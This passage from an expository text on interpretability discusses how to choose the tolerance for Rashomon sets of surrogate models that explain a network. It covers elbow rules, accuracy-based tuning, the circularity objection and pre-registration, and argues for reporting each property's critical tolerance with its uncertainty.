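The objection is right that the two trees aren't equally faithful in any deep sense, but the researcher's claim can still be a fact about the network. In the running example, the claim "every tree of depth three that matches the network on at least 95% of applicants uses income" is true, because the best tree without income disagrees on 5.5%. The bank's staffing explains why she chose 95%, but it doesn't affect whether the claim is true. For another bank that needs only a 94% match, the corresponding claim would be false, and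 the two banks wouldn't be contradicting each other. To avoid confusion, the researcher should include the margin in the claim and never set it below the rerun and sampling errors.

The objection is much stronger against conclusions about what the network ignores. At a 94% match, the second bank can use a backup tree that omits income. But income may still affect the network's decisions, so the bank shouldn't tell a rejected applicant that his income didn't affect the decision.

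## Choosing the tolerance by looking at what survives

A researcher with no noise floor or pending decision to guide her can still work out which properties are invariants at many tolerances and then choose a tolerance from the results. In the loan example with two correlated inputs, four properties survive at ε = 0.005 and only two at ε = 0.01. This way of choosing is controversial because she sees which properties survive before she chooses the tolerance.

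### The share of claims that survive

Laberge and colleagues base the choice on the share of claims about a prediction on which all good models agree. If Q is the list of questions they ask, such as which of two inputs mattered more, the share at each tolerance is

u(ε) = (questions in Q on which all models in R(ε) agree) / (all questions in Q)

If all the good models agree on 90 of the 120 questions about a prediction from 15 inputs, u is 0.75. The team plots u against ε and looks for an elbow, where the curve stops falling steeply. Past that point, a small increase in tolerance eliminates few further claims.

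The curve shows the same critical tolerances as a list would, but not which property each one belongs to. A question drops out when ε reaches the critical tolerance of the best model's answer to it, so u(ε) is the share of questions whose critical tolerance is above ε. Where the curve is flat, there are no critical tolerances.

Computing the curve exactly requires knowing the extremes of the whole Rashomon set. Laberge and colleagues therefore worked with model classes for which this is tractable, including additive models and kernel ridge regression. A search that covers only part of the set may miss the models that disagree, which would make the curve too high.

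### Two hundred dollars on a house

The team used the elbow rule in their study of house prices, which covered 1,446 houses with 15 features each. Their models were additive, with a flexible curve called a spline for each feature. They used the rule to choose the tolerance of $200 of extra error. At that tolerance, predictions for the cheapest house still ranged from $40,000 to $83,000, and the highest was about 60% above the sale price.

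The two figures are compatible because predictions can differ by much more than the average error increases. Suppose the best model has a root mean square error (the square root of the average squared error) of $20,000, and another model has one of $20,200. The second model's average squared error is higher by 8.04 million. This increase equals the average squared difference between the two models' predictions, by the formula for linear surrogates, which also covers splines fitted by least squares. The typical difference is the square root of 8.04 million, about $2,800, or 14 times the $200 increase in error.

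The difference can be even larger for an unusual house. If a model could change its prediction for just one of the 1,446 houses, the same tolerance would allow a change of about $108,000. Splines can't change the prediction for one house alone, but they have more freedom at the edges of the data, where few other houses constrain them.

Lowering the tolerance narrows the range only slowly, because the range's width grows with the square root of the excess loss. Shrinking the range for the cheapest house from $43,000 to $10,000 would have required lowering the tolerance from $200 to about $11. A researcher who wants to explain one prediction should therefore check the range for that prediction, even if the overall curve has a clear elbow.

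Laberge's team did not choose every tolerance this way. For the COMPAS scores, they set the tolerance at 2% above the lowest loss without tracing a curve. For random forests that predict income, they used an error limit of 0.17, at which the good forests agreed on 54% of the claims. That share may be too high, because they checked only large forests. They acknowledge that nobody knows what a good value of ε is.

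### When the elbow depends on the plot

The position of an elbow depends partly on the range of tolerances plotted. One common recipe draws a straight line from the first point of a curve to the last and picks the point furthest below that line. In the loan example, the four critical tolerances are 0.0076, 0.008, 0.0684 and 0.608. If the researcher plots tolerances up to 0.1, the recipe puts the elbow at 0.008, where two properties are left. If she plots the same curve up to 0.7, the elbow moves to 0.0684, where only one is left.

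For a linear surrogate with many properties, the curve can have an elbow at any scale. The critical tolerance of "a·w is positive" is a square: it is the distance of a·ŵ from zero, in suitable units, multiplied by itself. Suppose these distances are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Then

u(ε) = 1 − √ε

This curve falls steeply at first and then flattens, so it always seems to have an elbow. The straight-line recipe puts the elbow at exactly a quarter of the largest tolerance on the plot. Extending the plot from 0.04 to 0.4 therefore moves the elbow from 0.01 to 0.1, and the share of claims that survive there drops from 90% to 68%. Plotting the same numbers against √ε gives a straight line with no elbow.

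A real gap between critical tolerances remains when the axis changes. In the loan example, the same two properties survive at any tolerance from 0.008 to just under 0.0684, a more than eightfold range. Reporting that range is more informative than reporting an elbow, because it shows readers how far they can move the tolerance without changing the conclusions. But it doesn't give them a reason to choose a tolerance inside the range.

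Other studies choose the tolerance by the number of models it admits instead of the share of claims that survive. *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* uses a tolerance of 15% of the best error because it is a "stabilized midpoint" in a sweep of set sizes. On California house prices, this admits 16 models, all built by boosting, which adds many small trees together. On wine quality, it admits 27 models, 16 forests of trees and 11 built by boosting. A plateau in set size is weak evidence about invariants, because even one more model could contradict a claim, while a thousand more could enter without contradicting any.

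Laberge's team also used the curves to choose the degree of their splines, picking the one whose agreement fell most slowly as the tolerance grew. This makes sense if the candidates fit about equally well and the aim is to say as much as possible. It is risky for surrogates, because those from a rigid class can agree for the wrong reason. In the earlier example of a network that adds two inputs, single-split trees agree on using only the first input until the tolerance reaches 1.6 percentage points. Deeper trees can use both inputs and imitate the network better, but they may agree on less. Choosing the depth with the slowest-falling curve could therefore mean choosing the worse imitation. Researchers should rule out classes whose best surrogate is poor before comparing curves.

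### Tuning the tolerance for accuracy

Another option is to choose the tolerance at which the models predict best on held-out data, without considering the claims. *Unique Rashomon Sets for Robust Active Learning* does this for active learning, in which an algorithm decides which observations are worth paying someone to label. The good trees vote as a committee. At each step, the algorithm requests a label for the observation they disagree on most, adds the labeled observation to the training data and recomputes the Rashomon set.

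A very small tolerance gives a committee of near-identical trees, and a very large one brings in poor trees whose disagreements are mostly noise. On data about whether customers would accept a bar coupon, test accuracy rose until ε reached 0.016 and then fell. (The text calls this the average accuracy of the trees, but the graph's caption refers to the error of the whole committee.) The researchers recommend choosing the tolerance on data that the trees haven't seen, or going slightly higher if labels are too scarce to set any aside. They used 0.020 in their own experiments on the coupon data.

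The value of 0.016 depends heavily on that setting. The initial training set had 32 customers, so one extra mistake adds about 0.031 to a tree's loss, which also includes a penalty for complexity. Among equally complex trees, a tolerance of 0.016 allows no extra mistakes. It mainly limits how much more complex a tree may be.

Tuning on held-out accuracy is reasonable for active learning because the committee is used to make predictions. But accuracy can be completely insensitive to whether an invariant is true. In the loan example, the Rashomon set is an ellipse centred on the best weights, and averaging the predictions of all the surrogates in it gives the best surrogate's predictions, whatever the ellipse's size. Raising ε from 0.005 to 0.1 therefore reduces the number of invariants from four to one without changing the combined set's accuracy.

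Choosing the tolerance by the accuracy of a majority vote can let in surrogates that are clearly worse. Suppose the best tree disagrees with a network on 4% of inputs, and two others disagree on 8% each. If no two of the trees make a mistake on the same input, a vote among the three always matches the network, because two correct trees outvote each mistake. A researcher who chose the tolerance by held-out accuracy would then set it to at least four percentage points, which includes the two less faithful trees. If one of them doesn't use income, the researcher could no longer claim that every good tree uses income.

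Accuracy may also vary too little near its peak to identify one tolerance. *Horizon-Constrained Rashomon Sets for Chaotic Forecasting* (2026) selects among forecasting models by how useful they are for a decision. Its measure of usefulness peaks at an intermediate tolerance and stays within 5% of the peak over a range of tolerances. A slightly wrong tolerance therefore does a forecaster little harm, but a researcher looking for invariants might find different ones at each end of that range.

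When data are limited, the apparent peak may also be due to chance. Among the near-equal medical image classifiers that Lockfisch and colleagues trained, models that did well on the validation images often did worse on the test images, and vice versa. More queries would reduce this problem for surrogates, but there is even less reason to tune for prediction then, because anyone who can query the network can get its predictions directly.

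### The circularity objection

The main objection to choosing ε by looking at which claims survive is that it is circular. The tolerance is supposed to determine which claims the researcher may make. If she sees the claims first, she can choose a tolerance that keeps the one she likes. In the loan example, she can choose 0.005 if she wants to report that the network's score rises with savings, or 0.01 if she would rather not. These tolerances are 0.5% and 1% of the variance in the network's scores, and either would look reasonable in a paper.

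A researcher who chooses the tolerance by looking at which properties survive needn't be dishonest. Coker and colleagues write that, according to social psychologists, honest people drift towards their favourite hypotheses when they have a lot of discretion and many options, have no objective way to tell which option is best, and can see the result each one produces. A researcher looking at a labelled list of invariants at every tolerance meets all of these conditions.

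Her choice is limited, though, because invariants drop out in a fixed order as ε increases. She can't keep a claim without also keeping every claim that has a higher critical tolerance. Four properties could form 16 lists, but changing ε can produce only five of them. In the loan example, no tolerance keeps "w₂ is positive" and drops "w₁ is positive". She can get other lists by also changing the loss, the inputs or the class of surrogate, since any of these can change the order.

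Coker's team proposes reporting the lowest and highest results that any reasonable analyst could obtain, a range they call a hacking interval. (By "hacking" they mean honest researchers choosing among reasonable analyses, not dishonest manipulation.) One version of the interval covers all models whose loss is within a set limit. The analyst can then no longer choose a convenient model, but someone still has to set the limit, and a researcher who does so after seeing the intervals can choose a convenient limit instead.

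### Fixing the tolerance in advance

The simplest protection is to write ε down before looking at any explanation. Hsu and colleagues describe a typical tolerance as a drop in accuracy of 1–3%. Cui and Yang mention two other bases for choosing ε, the increase in risk that is acceptable in practice and statistical tests of whether the models differ. A researcher can use any of these to set ε without knowing which properties will survive.

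Registering the tolerance in advance answers the charge of circularity but doesn't make the chosen tolerance right. In the earlier tree example, the critical tolerance of "uses income" is 1.5 percentage points. Two researchers could register tolerances of one point and two points, both within the convention, and reach different conclusions even if neither looked at the results first. Coker and colleagues make much the same point about pre-registration in general, that reasonable researchers could still disagree even if all researchers were unbiased.

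A conventional tolerance can also be wrong for a particular network. For the network that approves 97% of applicants, every tolerance from one to three points admits the tree that approves everyone. Committing to a rule is safer than committing to a number. For example, the researcher could set the tolerance at half the excess loss of the best surrogate that ignores its inputs. This rule gives half a point for this network and three points for the network that approves 90% of applicants. The factor of one half is arbitrary, but once she has committed to it, she can't adjust it to save a claim.

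Requiring the tolerance to sit at an elbow in the curve gives partial protection. If the curve has one wide flat stretch, an analyst who wants to keep a claim from the steep part has to put the tolerance somewhere visibly odd. The rule is binding only if she also fixes the list of questions, the range of tolerances on the plot and the method for finding the elbow. Otherwise she can move the elbow by changing the axis, or flatten the curve by adding questions with obvious answers.

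She could also ask a colleague to compute the curve and remove the names of the properties. She would then choose ε knowing how many claims survive but not which ones. She could still favor an ε that gives a long list, and if there are only four properties, she may be able to guess which one each step belongs to. Guessing would be much harder with 120 questions about each prediction.

### Reporting the critical tolerances

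A researcher can avoid choosing a tolerance by publishing each property with its critical tolerance, so that readers can apply their own cut-offs. For the loan network, the researcher would report that the best surrogate explains 61.6% of the variance in the network's scores.

| Property | Critical tolerance | Variance explained by the best surrogate without it |
|---|---|---|
| w₂ is positive | 0.0076 | 60.8% |
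| w₁ exceeds w₂ | 0.008 | 60.8% |
| w₁ is positive | 0.0684 | 54.8% |
| w₁ + w₂ is positive | 0.608 | 0.8% |

Readers can compare the second column with the tolerance they have in mind, or use the last column if they don't have one. Few people would insist that 61.6% is meaningfully better than 60.8%, and nobody would say that a surrogate explaining 0.8% of the variance is nearly as good. Readers are most likely to disagree about the claim in the third row.

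This is the best of the three replies to the circularity objection, because a published critical tolerance leaves no cut-off for the researcher to adjust. It also makes the source of a disagreement easier to find. If two people disagree about whether good surrogates need a positive weight on income, the table shows that they disagree about whether 54.8% is close enough to 61.6%.

A researcher could still compute the critical tolerances of 50 properties and publish only the ten highest, so she should fix the list of properties in advance, or at least publish all 50 results. Critical tolerances also depend on the loss, the inputs and the class of surrogate. The four rows above describe linear surrogates, and splines might give different values.

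A critical tolerance is an estimate, and reporting it without its uncertainty can make it look more certain than it is. In a test on 1,000 inputs, the estimate for "uses income" was 1.5 points, with a standard error of 0.59 points. The approximate 95% interval, from 0.3 to 2.7 points, is too wide to help a reader choose between tolerances of one and two points. With 100,000 inputs and the same pattern of disagreements, the interval would be about 1.4 to 1.6 points. If the search was incomplete, the researcher should publish the bounds she has. Given bounds of 0.4 and 1.5 points, a reader with a tolerance of 0.3 points can tell whether all surrogates share the property, while a reader with a tolerance of one point can see that the question is still open.

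### Breakdown points

Econometricians have a similar practice. They report a breakdown point, which is the largest violation of an assumption at which a conclusion still holds, instead of asserting that the assumption is exactly true.

The debate over smoking and lung cancer in the 1950s shows how useful such a number can be. The two were strongly correlated, but sceptics suggested that an unmeasured gene might cause both. Coker and colleagues recount how Cornfield and others worked out what the gene would have to be like if smoking had no effect. For example, if smokers have nine times the cancer risk of non-smokers, a gene that explains the whole difference has to be at least nine times as common among smokers. Scientists judged the required properties biologically implausible, which made the genetic explanation less convincing.

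A critical tolerance has the same form. It is the amount of faithfulness a reader would have to give up before a claim fails. Biologists could use what they knew about genes to judge whether the required gene was plausible, but no one could discover in the same way whether a surrogate that explains 54.8% of the variance is "as good as" one that explains 61.6%. That depends on sampling error, on noise in the network's outputs, or on what the reader wants to do with the surrogate.

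Econometrics also has cases that need no tolerance. Under partial identification, several values of a quantity fit the available data equally well, no matter how much more data of the same type one collects. Parikh treats this as the Rashomon effect with a tolerance of zero. The corresponding surrogates are exact ties, such as the 85 perfect circuits in the small XOR network, and every reader has to reject a property that any of them lacks.

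When a property's critical tolerance is above zero, a reader who must make a decision still needs a cut-off. Suppose an auditor will make a bank justify its network's use of income only if every good tree uses income. If the critical tolerance is 1.5 points, every good tree uses income when "good" means within one point of the best tree, but not when it means within two. The auditor therefore has to pick a tolerance, and if she sees the critical tolerance first, she can pick one that gives the answer she wanted.
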